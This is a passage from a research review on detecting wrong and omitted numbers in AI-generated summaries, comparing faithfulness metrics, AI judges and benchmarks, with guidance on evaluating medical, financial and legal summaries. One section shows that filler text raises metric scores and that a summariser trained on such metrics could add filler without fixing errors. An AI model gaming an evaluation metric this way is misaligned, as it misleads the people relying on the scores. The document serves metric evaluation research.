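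Katwe and colleagues recommend MiniCheck for flagging unfaithful summaries and CHI for ranking models. MiniCheck gave seven of the 16 summarisers a perfect score, so it can't rank 21 of the 120 possible pairs. The researchers attribute the perfect scores to copied sentences, which the source trivially supports. But MiniCheck had a higher system-level correlation with consistency than CHI (0.35 against 0.25), so the case for CHI as a ranking tool depends on qualities other than consistency.

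Katwe and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of their evidence. They describe three annotators who rated numerical faithfulness separately, but write in their ethics statement that they collected no new human data. They report testing the quantity index against "quantity-specific human judgments", but the index's results, 0.39 for summarisers and 0.080 for single summaries, are identical to those against SummEval's general ratings. The simplest explanation is that both sets of results come from the general ratings, in which case nobody has compared the index with human ratings of numerical faithfulness. It is also unclear where the MiniCheck results came from, because the researchers list MiniCheck among the metrics they did not run when describing their method.

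### Human ratings of numbers in financial summaries

To test their metric, Table-Grounded Faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues split summaries of 150 annual reports into claims and had three annotators rate samples of the claims from 1 to 5. In the ratings of numeric grounding, a context mismatch counted as an error. The annotators didn't know which method had written a claim or how the metric had scored it.

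| What the annotators rated | Claims | Correlation with the metric (ρ) | All three ratings identical | Ratings within one point | Alpha between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric grounding | 167 | 0.52 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.60 |
| Analysis support | 171 | 0.31 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.48 |
| Relation consistency | 139 | 0.63 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.53 |

The correlation for numeric grounding is moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.63. The metric's correlation was highest for relation consistency, which is whether a summary links a figure to the right explanation. AlignScore and SummaC had lower correlations on all three dimensions, and the gap was widest for relation consistency. They produce one general score for each claim, so the comparison favours a metric with a separate score for each dimension.

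The 0.52 can't be compared directly with MiniCheck's 0.38 on SummEval, because the 0.52 is for single claims about numbers in financial reports, while the 0.38 is for whole news summaries, most of which have the top rating.

The study tests how well the judge model interprets evidence, but not whether the metric finds the right evidence in a report of some 35,000 tokens. The annotators saw only the passages and table rows that the metric's search step had found, and were told to judge the claim against those alone. If the search missed the table that supports a correct figure, the annotators and the judge model would both mark the claim as unsupported, and the study would count this as agreement.

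### How reliable the human ratings are

The three annotators in this study agreed only moderately about numbers, even though it might seem clear-cut whether a figure matches its source. Numeric grounding had the highest alpha of the three dimensions, but all three annotators gave the same rating to only 116 of the 167 claims.

When annotators disagreed, they usually disagreed by a lot. Their ratings differed on 51 claims, and on about 40 of these the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. We would expect this if some annotators thought a number was right and others thought it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues don't report the reasons, but annotators may have differed over which period or measure a figure belonged to, since digits are easy to compare.

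Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that because human ratings of faithfulness are so noisy, a perfect correlation with them may be an unrealistic goal. A rough calculation shows how much this matters here. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of

3α / (1 + 2α) = 0.82

Even a perfect metric would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.90, the square root of 0.82. Most of the gap between 0.52 and 1 therefore comes from the metric, and only a small part comes from disagreement between annotators.

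The choice of annotators also makes a large difference. Alpha among SummEval's experts was 0.41 in the first round of rating and 0.71 in the second, according to Haldar and colleagues. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SummEval found no correlation between expert and crowd ratings. Haldar and colleagues note that the crowd workers rated the four qualities almost interchangeably, which suggests that many of them gave a general impression instead of checking the article. A metric that agreed closely with such ratings might still be poor at finding wrong numbers.

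The rating scale can change how people rank summarisers when their scores are close. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), crowd workers rated four summarisers of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On a five-point scale, PEGASUS came second with an average of 3.89 and BERTSUM third with 3.86, but on a ten-point scale BERTSUM came second and PEGASUS third.

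### Older benchmarks and conflicting metrics

Researchers have labelled types of error to get more detail than a single consistency rating gives. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes how FRANK (2021) compares metrics' correlations with human judgments. FRANK also labels the errors in each summary. Its error types include wrong entities, wrong circumstances such as time or place, and information from outside the article. None is specific to numbers, so a wrong year and a wrong city can fall into the same group.

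Tang, Goyal and colleagues assembled AggreFact in 2022 from FRANK, SummEval and other collections. They found that no metric was best for every type of error, and that much of the apparent progress in detecting errors came from summaries by older models. AggreFact doesn't treat errors in numbers as a separate type either.

Metrics that do well on one dataset often fail on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of metric on dialogue and question answering. Only GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human labels consistently. Its weighted F1 averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. An entailment classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of similar dialogues, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two sets from another benchmark.

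Some of the agreement between metrics was misleading. On two of the datasets, two metrics labelled every answer a hallucination. They matched the better metrics on most answers only because most answers in those datasets did contain hallucinations. The reverse could happen with financial summaries, where nearly all numbers are right, so a metric that accepted every number would usually agree with a good one.

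Zhou and colleagues' results for summaries of annual reports contain a similar conflict. On the sections about company results, one version of the summariser BART scored 94.6 out of 100 on AlignScore, the second-highest of ten methods, but only 54.3 on Table-Grounded Faithfulness. Across the seven methods that read the report's text, the two metrics' rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.32. Seven methods are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a company choosing a summariser would pick a different one depending on which metric it used.

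### Scores that change when the facts don't

Correlation with human ratings doesn't show which features of a summary affect a metric's score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, investigated this with a simple classifier that used only surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier confidently predicted the human verdict, and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse on the hard summaries. A summary that gives last year's operating income as this year's would probably be hard, because almost all its words match the source.

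They then took summaries with known errors and compared how the metrics' scores changed after two kinds of edit. In the first, people corrected the errors. In the second, GPT-4 reworded the summary without changing its meaning, or someone added an unrelated but accurate sentence from the source. A good metric's score should change after the first kind of edit but not after the second.

QuestEval's scores didn't improve meaningfully after the corrections. For SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, adding the unrelated sentence often raised the score as much as correcting the errors did. Averaging over sentences probably explains part of this. GPT-4o-mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to rate each summary directly, was the steadiest of the six.

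Text with no factual content could raise scores too. Adding the words "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate raised scores on those four metrics by about 0.10 to 0.15 on average. In one example, chosen for its large effect, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim would go from failing to passing, although the date was the same. Training a summariser to maximise such a metric could therefore add filler without reducing errors.

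The judge model had a different weakness. In rare cases, its own knowledge overrode the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it sources rewritten to contradict well-known facts, along with one summary that followed the source and one that was true but unsupported. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources.

### Harmless edits in long documents

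Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated this kind of test with science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited human-written summaries in seven ways that were supposed to preserve their accuracy. The average scores for the summaries of court judgments show how differently the metrics reacted:

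| Version of the summary | AlignScore | SummaC-Conv | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Shortened | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Simplified | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| With an unrelated source sentence | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Reworded with negations | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

MiniCheck was the most stable of the three, except on the negated versions, where its scores fell sharply. That fall is weak evidence against it, because many of the lower scores may have been right. In the published example, negation reversed the meaning by changing "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" to "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics". An automatic check also found that 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries contradicted the originals, compared with 3% or less for the other edits.

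AlignScore's reaction to paraphrasing is harder to justify, since the check found almost no contradictions in the paraphrased summaries. Its scores also depended heavily on how much of the source it was given. When it compared each summary sentence with single sentences from the judgment, the original summaries averaged 0.36. With two neighbouring sentences included on either side, the same summaries averaged 0.64, above the usual threshold of 0.5.

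Mujahid and colleagues had no human ratings of faithfulness for these summaries, so they could measure only whether a score stayed the same when it should have, not whether it was right. On the court judgments, scores also tended to fall for summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. The study didn't include financial documents, but an annual report may discuss operating income in dozens of similar sentences, so a claim about it could also score lower.

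## How many wrong numbers current detectors catch

The strongest language models catch nearly every wrong number when they compare a one-sentence summary with the source sentence it restates. In summaries of long stories, GPT-5.2 missed about one wrong number in six and flagged 18% to 30% of the faithful summaries. Many of these results come from errors researchers planted, so they depend on how closely planted errors resemble real ones.

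### Testing with planted errors

To measure recall, researchers need texts whose errors they already know. At the error rate of about 5% in the 2024 hand count, someone would have to check about 4,000 numbers to find 200 wrong ones. Planting errors is much quicker than finding real ones. A researcher changes one thing in a correct summary and tests whether the detector flags it, then runs the detector on the unchanged summaries to measure the false-alarm rate.

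When people or programs plant errors to test a detector, they may plant ones that a summariser would never make. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of research on detecting hallucinations, warns that results on planted errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. As a compromise, some benchmarks use errors that a model makes under conditions designed to cause them, such as not having the document it needs to answer a question.

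*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) was an early planted-error test for summaries. Annotators put one error into each summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article with the smallest possible edit, which produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. In one summary, an annotator changed the value of seized drugs from more than $105 million to more than $250 million. The 250 probably came from a different seizure in the article, of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine.

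BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a summary, scored the altered version lower than the unaltered one in 91.9% of the pairs for which annotators had to insert a given type of error. But its AUC on the same summaries was only 60.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Its scores usually showed which of two versions was worse, but they did not reliably show whether a summary contained an error when there was only one version, as there is when someone checks a new summary.

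The planted errors were harder to detect than real ones. Most metrics had an AUC of 50% to 70% on the planted errors, compared with 70% to 84% on errors that summarisers had made themselves in a similar set of news summaries. Ma and colleagues had no separate category for numbers, and the metrics they tested are now old.

Newer work has found the opposite, with detectors doing much better on planted errors than on real ones. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which tests models on long image captions, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 at locating planted errors and 0.10 at locating real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of error, so a planted-error test may show which detector is better even if detectors find far fewer real errors than their scores suggest.

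Detectors can also learn from planted errors. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a model trained only on errors planted in scientific peer reviews found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the model also raised about 250 false alarms.

### A wrong number next to its evidence

The most detailed test of numbers is the set of 1,500 sentence pairs that Zhang built from scientific papers. Language models did nearly all the work:

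1. A program selected sentences with one to three quantities from papers in biomedicine, materials science and computer science.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a one-sentence summary of each to fit a given label, such as "scale error".
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini labelled every summary independently. They agreed on 1,360.
4. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the label for the other 140.

There are five labels:

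| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same facts, possibly in other units | 95 °C becomes 368.15 K |
| Unit error | A unit for a different kind of quantity | 12 nM becomes 12 mg/mL |
| Scale error | A value wrong by a factor of ten or more | 92% becomes 9.2% |
| Relation error | A reversed comparison, a value attached to the wrong thing, or a smaller change in a value | 24 hours becomes 48 hours |
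| Unsupported | An added claim | "the highest ever reported" |

In the worked example, "relation error" covers both the fabricated 18% growth and the $455 million from the wrong year. The results therefore can't show whether context mismatches are harder to catch than fabricated numbers.

Zhang labelled 50 of the summaries, chosen at random, by hand and agreed with the models on 47. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 84% to 98%. All three disagreements were between "scale error" and "relation error", for values that differed by less than a factor of ten. Zhang calls these borderline cases, but the definitions make them relation errors, so either Zhang or the models misapplied the rule.

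The table gives F1 for each label. Macro-F1 is the average of the five.

| Detector | Correct | Unit | Scale | Relation | Unsupported | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.714 | 0.337 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.275 | 0.295 |
| Simple unit rules | 0.373 | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0 | 0.299 | 0.385 |
| Zhang's rule-based verifier | 0.413 | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.358 | 0.684 | 0.537 |
| Small trained classifier | 0.855 | 0.923 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.930 | 0.899 |
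| GPT-5.5 | 0.957 | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.973 |

The simple rules extract the quantities from both sentences, pair them by position and compare their units and sizes. Zhang's fuller verifier also checks for reversed comparisons, swapped entities and phrases such as "due to" that appear only in the summary. Both methods did far worse than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had only the definitions and four examples.

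Claude Opus 4.7's small lead over GPT-5.5 may not be real. Claude had chosen the official labels for 140 of the 1,500 summaries, and it would get those right by giving the same answers again.

Zhang trained the 400-million-parameter classifier five times, each time on 1,200 pairs, and tested it on the other 300. The five training runs took about 15 minutes in total on one graphics card. But the 1,500 summaries came from only 741 source sentences, and although Zhang describes balancing the labels between the training and test sets, he doesn't mention keeping summaries of the same sentence in the same set. The classifier had therefore probably seen many of the test set's source sentences in training, which would raise its score.

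#### Why ready-made checkers scored zero on scale errors

Zhang tested six ready-made checkers, including MiniCheck, and all of them scored exactly zero on scale errors. The paper concludes that none of them can detect a wrong magnitude. Its appendix contains a simpler explanation. These checkers only decide whether the source supports a summary, so Zhang used fixed rules to turn each verdict into one of the five labels:

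- If the checker accepts the summary, the label is "correct".
- If it rejects a summary that contains a new phrase such as "due to", the label is "unsupported".
- If it rejects a summary with a reversed comparison, the label is "relation error".
- If it rejects any other summary, the label is "unit error".

These rules never map a verdict to the label "scale error", so they alone explain the score of zero. Even a checker that rejected all 240 summaries with scale errors would have scored zero on them.

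The rules also lower the overall scores. Even if a checker gave the right verdict every time and the rules sorted everything except scale errors correctly, all 240 scale errors would be labelled "unit error" along with the 236 real unit errors. That would reduce F1 for that label to 0.66 and macro-F1 to 0.73, compared with the small classifier's macro-F1 of 0.899.

The scores for "correct" are a fairer test because they depend only on whether the checker accepted each summary. MiniCheck's score of 0.714 means it accepted at most 267 of the 1,167 faulty summaries, so it flagged at least 77% of them. With that score, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. MiniCheck is clearly better at this task than its macro-F1 of 0.295 suggests, but the published figures don't show how many of the faulty summaries it caught had scale errors.

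Two other checkers gave extreme results, possibly because the set-up didn't suit them. VeriFastScore scored the same as a program that accepts everything, and Granite Guardian accepted none of the 333 correct summaries.

#### Correct numbers in different units

The small classifier accepted only 36.5% of correct summaries with converted units before it was trained on such conversions, and 98.2% afterwards. Before the training, it rejected 115 of these summaries and labelled 99 of them as scale errors. The changed digits apparently triggered those labels even though the amounts were equal.

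Larger models can have the same problem to a lesser degree. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 83.4% of the correct conversions. Zhang's rule-based verifier accepted only 48.1%, although it has a table of conversion factors.

Zhang also ran the classifier on 206 claims from SciFact-Open, an existing collection of scientific claims with evidence. It flagged 97.0% of the claims that the evidence contradicted, but also 37.1% of those that the evidence supported. After the training on converted units, it flagged 95.1% and 28.6%, respectively. A classifier with a macro-F1 of about 0.9 on Zhang's own sentences therefore still raised false alarms on more than a quarter of the supported claims in SciFact-Open.

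### Wrong numbers in summaries of long documents

In Zhang's test, the detector gets the right source sentence and has at most three quantities to compare. *LongNovel* (2026) gives a judge model a summary and a long stretch of the Chinese novel or English book it covers, without picking out the relevant sentences. The judge has to return a consistency score and an explanation. The sources run from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 12,000 to 75,000 English words. The annual reports in Zhou and colleagues' study, at about 35,000 tokens, would be near the shorter end.

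Half of the 600 test summaries are faulty. The published counts imply that 156 of these 300 contain planted errors and the other 144 contain errors that GPT-4o and two smaller models made. This mixture makes the test more realistic than one with planted errors alone, although the results don't separate the two kinds of error.

Wrong numbers were among the easiest errors to find. GPT-5.2 found 82.8% of them, compared with 36.3% of errors in the order of events. An error counted as found only if the judge's explanation identified it. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 64 wrong numbers and 29 of 80 ordering errors. If those are the counts, the 95% confidence interval for the 82.8% is about 72% to 90%.

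People also found numerical errors easy to spot. Two annotators agreed on all 22 summaries with numerical errors that they checked. They saw each faulty summary next to a faithful one, which makes a changed number stand out. The annotators who rated numbers in financial summaries had no faithful version to compare against, and they agreed much less.

In one published example, a summary puts the number of candidates in an examination hall at more than 26,000, when the source gives more than 20,600. In another case, the summary takes a real number from the source but attaches it to the wrong event. A novel describes an emperor who leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion and sends 70,000 to a different war, but the summary says he sent 70,000 to put down the rebellion. DeepSeek V4, acting as the judge, gave this summary 5 out of 5 and reported no hallucinations. The benchmark puts both kinds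 of error in one category, so recall may be lower than 82.8% for real numbers used in the wrong context.

#### How length affects recall and false alarms

The next table covers all types of error. Each cell gives the share of faulty summaries the judge flagged, then the share of faithful summaries it flagged.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
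| GPT-5.2 | 77% / 20% | 74% / 20% | 80% / 18% | 78% / 30% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 73% / 16% | 87% / 25% | 84% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% / 24% | 72% / 39% | 74% / 38% | 68% / 34% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58% / 7% | 52% / 5% | 38% / 2% | 36% / 2% |

DeepSeek V3 accepted more faulty summaries as the source got longer, which fits the general decline the researchers describe, but GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash flagged about the same share at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000. The two longest levels have only 50 faulty summaries each, so GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%, rather than the measured 78%.

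These rates probably overstate how many individual errors the judges found. A faulty summary can contain several errors, and a judge gets credit for flagging the summary even if it found only one of them or mistakenly flagged a correct sentence instead.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is a serious problem when most summaries are faithful. If GPT-5.2 had the same rates on other documents as it had at 100,000 tokens, about two thirds of its flags would be right when 43% of the summaries contained an error, but fewer than a quarter would be right when 10% did.

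The judge's accuracy also depends on how its prompt is arranged. Putting the summary before the source instead of after it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate at 64,000 tokens from 38% to 76% and lowered the share of faulty summaries it flagged from 74% to 56%.

Checking summaries in pieces helped only a judge that was already accurate. The researchers compared each short piece of a summary with a matching part of the book, and failed the summary if any piece failed. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's recall from 80% to 86% and its false-alarm rate from 18% to 20%. DeepSeek V3's recall rose from 38% to 86%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 84%. There were so many pieces to check that even occasional mistakes caused most of the faithful summaries to fail.

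A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck flagged at most 2% of the faulty summaries at any length. MiniCheck is meant for single sentences and short documents, so this result reflects its use on whole books more than its ability to compare numbers.

Training can make a small model much better at flagging faulty summaries. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 16% of them at 16,000 tokens before training and 57% afterwards, with a false-alarm rate of about 3% both times. Most of the gain came from adding planted errors to the training data. But about half of the faulty test summaries also contain planted errors, made by the same method, so the gain may be smaller on errors a summariser makes itself.

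### When a detector flags everything

High recall means little if a detector also flags correct text. *FinVerBench* shows an extreme example of this. It tests whether models can find an inconsistent number in a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement. The model has no summary to check, so it has to compare the figures with each other. For example, net income should be the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement.

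The statements come from the filings of 43 large American companies. A program changes one number by 0.5% to 20% or more. The main comparison uses 43 correct sets of statements and 62 with a planted error:

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
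| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Rule-based program | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |

Nine of the 14 language models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. Seven of them, including GPT-5.5, flagged every statement they saw, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can tell wrong statements from correct ones. GPT-5.5 had done very well on Zhang's sentence pairs, so a model's performance as a detector depends heavily on the task.

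The models' arithmetic was usually right. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the statement gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other assets that made up the difference. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 came from real differences of this kind, so a calculator wouldn't have prevented them.

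The prompt probably made the problem worse by listing simplified sums for the models to check, which may have led them to treat the visible lines as complete. The author therefore warns against reading the results as a ranking of models. Checking a summary against its full source would leave fewer lines missing, but a judge given only a few retrieved passages could make the same mistake by rejecting a number whose evidence is elsewhere.

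Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on the format of the planted errors. The program inserted values such as $534.66 million into statements that otherwise used whole millions, and Claude's explanations sometimes cited the odd decimals as the reason for flagging them. After the author rounded the planted values, Claude's recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, still without a false alarm, and Qwen's fell from 93.5% to 83.9%. Because the test included only 43 correct statements, Claude's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

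Another flaw was that the program planted 119 of the 1,942 errors in numbers the model never saw, which made them impossible to find. The author excluded these from the results. Including them would have made recall look too low, the opposite of the odd decimals' effect.

False alarms are also a problem in running text. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests models on errors in financial documents and finds that GPT-4o catches many of them but also flags a lot of correct text. In one case, it marked "2025" as an invalid date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter report for 2025. Two Qwen3 models did worse on every type of error with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so newer reasoning models may be less prone to such mistakes.

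### Errors that are still hard to find

The strongest models almost always catch a changed digit when they check it against the sentence it came from. Cheaper detectors can still fail on cases that look simple. For example, the detector Li and Liu used on their fine-tuned financial models missed 46.6% of the fabricated amounts that had no currency sign.

It is much harder to detect when a summary has joined two real facts wrongly. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, tested judges on the natural errors in 192 summaries of conversations. In one type of error, wrong linking, everything in the statement comes from the source, but the summary connects the wrong items. This is the general form of a context mismatch. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on wrong linking was 68.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Both scored about 73% at detecting explanations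 that a summary had added from outside the source.

The conversations had only 4 to 20 turns, so length can't explain the low scores. The errors weren't specifically about numbers, and a wrong year may be easier to spot than a wrongly linked adjective. GPT-5 also scored only 55.0% on words that changed the meaning, a category that Ramnath and colleagues judged fairly strictly. Some of the gap between these results and Zhang's may therefore come from what the annotators counted as an error.

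Finding a contradiction without knowing where to look is also difficult. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models whole scientific manuscripts with known errors. Reading only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numerical contradictions and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither found any case where the text reversed a trend. Both models are much weaker than the current best. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in whole papers. Reviewing with a single prompt caught 45.8% of small changes to mathematical expressions, and a more elaborate reviewing system caught 47.3%.

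GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the strongest detectors in these experiments, but newer models have replaced them and may well do better on long documents. A convincing test of the newer models would use errors that summarisers made themselves, count context mismatches separately from fabricated numbers, and report both recall and the per-number false-alarm rate.

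## How to evaluate summaries of medical, financial and legal documents

An organisation that plans to use AI summaries needs to test them on its own documents to estimate how many numbers will be wrong or missing. Published benchmarks are a poor guide because error rates vary with the documents, the model and the instructions. The testing steps are largely the same in medicine, finance and law, but the fields differ in which numbers matter, where the correct values come from and how much harm an error can do.

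### Listing the numbers first

The first step is to list the numbers from the source that a summary must contain, before anyone has seen the summary. A check that starts from the summary can find wrong numbers but not missing ones. Evaluators who have already read a fluent summary may also accept its choice of numbers too easily.

Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, used a fixed list to test an AI scribe, a program that turns a medical conversation into notes. Pharmacists recorded 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and the researchers checked 2,160 entries, including each drug's name, strength and dosing directions. Working from audio alone, the scribe got 410 entries wrong, 358 of them by omission. Someone who checked only what the notes contained would have missed these omissions and found only the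 other 52 errors.

Entries for a drug's strength and form were the worst affected. The scribe got 28% of them right from audio alone and 97% when it also had video from smart glasses, because these details were often visible on the package but not said aloud. A note that leaves out an unspoken strength is faithful to the audio, but a doctor can't prescribe from it.

The test should also include sources that lack a figure readers would expect, with "not stated" as the correct entry. The fine-tuned models in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* invented amounts mainly when the source had none, so a test with only documents full of figures could miss the problem.

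### Recording each number as a full quantity

Each entry on the list needs to include every detail that the summary could get wrong. The table shows one entry each for medicine, finance and law. The medical and legal cases are invented, and the financial one is from the worked example.

| | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | 25 mg | $410 million | 36 months |
| What it measures | Single dose of metoprolol | Operating income | Prison sentence on count 1 |
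| Whom it concerns | The patient | The whole company | The first defendant |
| Period or timing | Twice a day from 4 March | Fiscal 2025 | Concurrent with 24 months on count 2 |
| Rounding allowed | None | To the nearest $10 million | None |

A summary that gives the dose as 25 mg once a day has the right value and unit but halves the daily amount. In the legal case, the defendant serves the two sentences at the same time, so the total is 36 months, but a summariser that adds them will report 60 months.

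Legal sums and dates need similar care. A judgment may contain the amount a claimant asked for, the amount the court awarded and the amount still payable after deductions. If an order gives a party 28 days from 3 March, the deadline is a derived number that depends on whether 3 March itself counts. The list should contain the printed date, the calculated deadline and the rule used to calculate it.

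The list will contain mistakes too. In the scribe study, a second pharmacist questioned 45 of the 2,160 reference entries and a third reviewer changed 11, or 0.5%. Some of those changes reflected differences in clinical judgment. With video, the scribe made 46 errors, or 2.1%, so mistakes in the list would have had a modest effect. But a 0.5% error rate in the list would be too high for a test meant to show an error rate below 0.1%. When the summary and the list disagree, someone should therefore check the source before counting an error.

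### Using company filings as an answer key

Financial summaries are easier to check because American companies file many of their figures with computer-readable XBRL tags. Lijo (2026) used these tags in *Counting the Bandages* to check short briefs on the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The filings were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the figures. Lijo also looked for twelve tagged figures from each of 30 companies in the companies' printed statements and found all of them.

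Tagged data still has gaps. *FinVerBench* started with 50 companies and dropped seven, mostly because they used non-standard tags or lacked important lines. The remaining companies averaged 37 items each for the current year. The management discussions in the 2024 hand count averaged 480 numbers each, so a person would still have to add many figures to an answer key built from tags.

A second safeguard is to compare figures that appear more than once in the source. The mining company BHP, for example, gives its 2024 net assets of $49,120 million in three tables of its annual report. If one table had a different figure, a summariser could copy it faithfully and still mislead the reader. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20% of the numerical facts in such documents appear more than once.

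The hard part is finding the repeats, because a document with thousands of numbers has millions of possible pairs. Pang and colleagues' system works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each number, together with its table, into a vector that represents its meaning, and the system keeps only pairs with similar vectors.
2. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the two numbers in each remaining pair refer to the same fact.
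3. A simple rule checks whether their values agree.

The system matched numbers with an F1 of about 90% and took 40.8 seconds per document on four graphics cards. An earlier system called AutoCheck, which used simpler matching, cut auditors' working hours by 52% to 68%. Most figures appear only once, and neither system can check those.

In a hospital, laboratory results and prescriptions in the electronic record could serve as a similar key. Contracts and judgments rarely have tags, so a lawyer would usually have to write the key by hand. The legal studies described earlier don't give an error rate to start from, because they used news articles or had no human ratings of faithfulness.

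### Checking each number in four ways

The evaluator should ask four questions about every number in the summary:

- Does the value match, within the rounding allowed?
- Is the unit right, including "thousand", "million" or "billion"?
- Does the summary attach the number to the right item, person or company, and period?
- If the number is derived, did the summariser use the right inputs and the right calculation?

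Recording each type of error separately, instead of just marking a number "wrong", helps people correct the summariser. If most errors are in the units, the cause may be a missing note such as "in thousands". If most are numbers attached to the wrong item, the summariser may be losing column headings.

Code can do part of the checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which two models from different companies extract numerical statements from a scientific paper. The system accepts a statement only if both models and a separate re-reader report the same number. Fixed functions then run one of eleven checks, such as adding up a table row or testing whether percentages sum to 100. Agreement protects against misread digits, but both models could still choose the wrong row.

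Judging a summary as a whole does not replace checking each number, because people tend to forgive isolated errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models had all flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the dataset. An annotator reviewed a sample of them and found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

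Overall scores from models have a similar weakness. *PaperAnchor* (2026) put five wrong numbers into scientific papers and asked language models to review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of errors of each type alongside any overall score.

### Counting omissions

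Omissions need a separate error rate, as Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) show in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and procedures. Two doctors checked each note for statements its transcript didn't support and for information it left out, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

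| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported statements, so a hospital that counted only unsupported statements would have missed 77% of the major errors. Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported statements are more likely to cause harm, but this is true only when comparing one error with another.

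These rates don't predict how often today's scribes make errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, some of the 18 combinations worked badly, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were developing. They also counted sentences with any kind of error, not just wrong numbers.

Other medical studies contain little more about numbers. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies, only two of which counted hallucinations or errors. One of the two found three invented scores on a common memory test in GPT-4's output and 27 in the output of LLaMA-2, an older open model. All six AI scribes tested in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out, but the researchers saw no errors in numbers.

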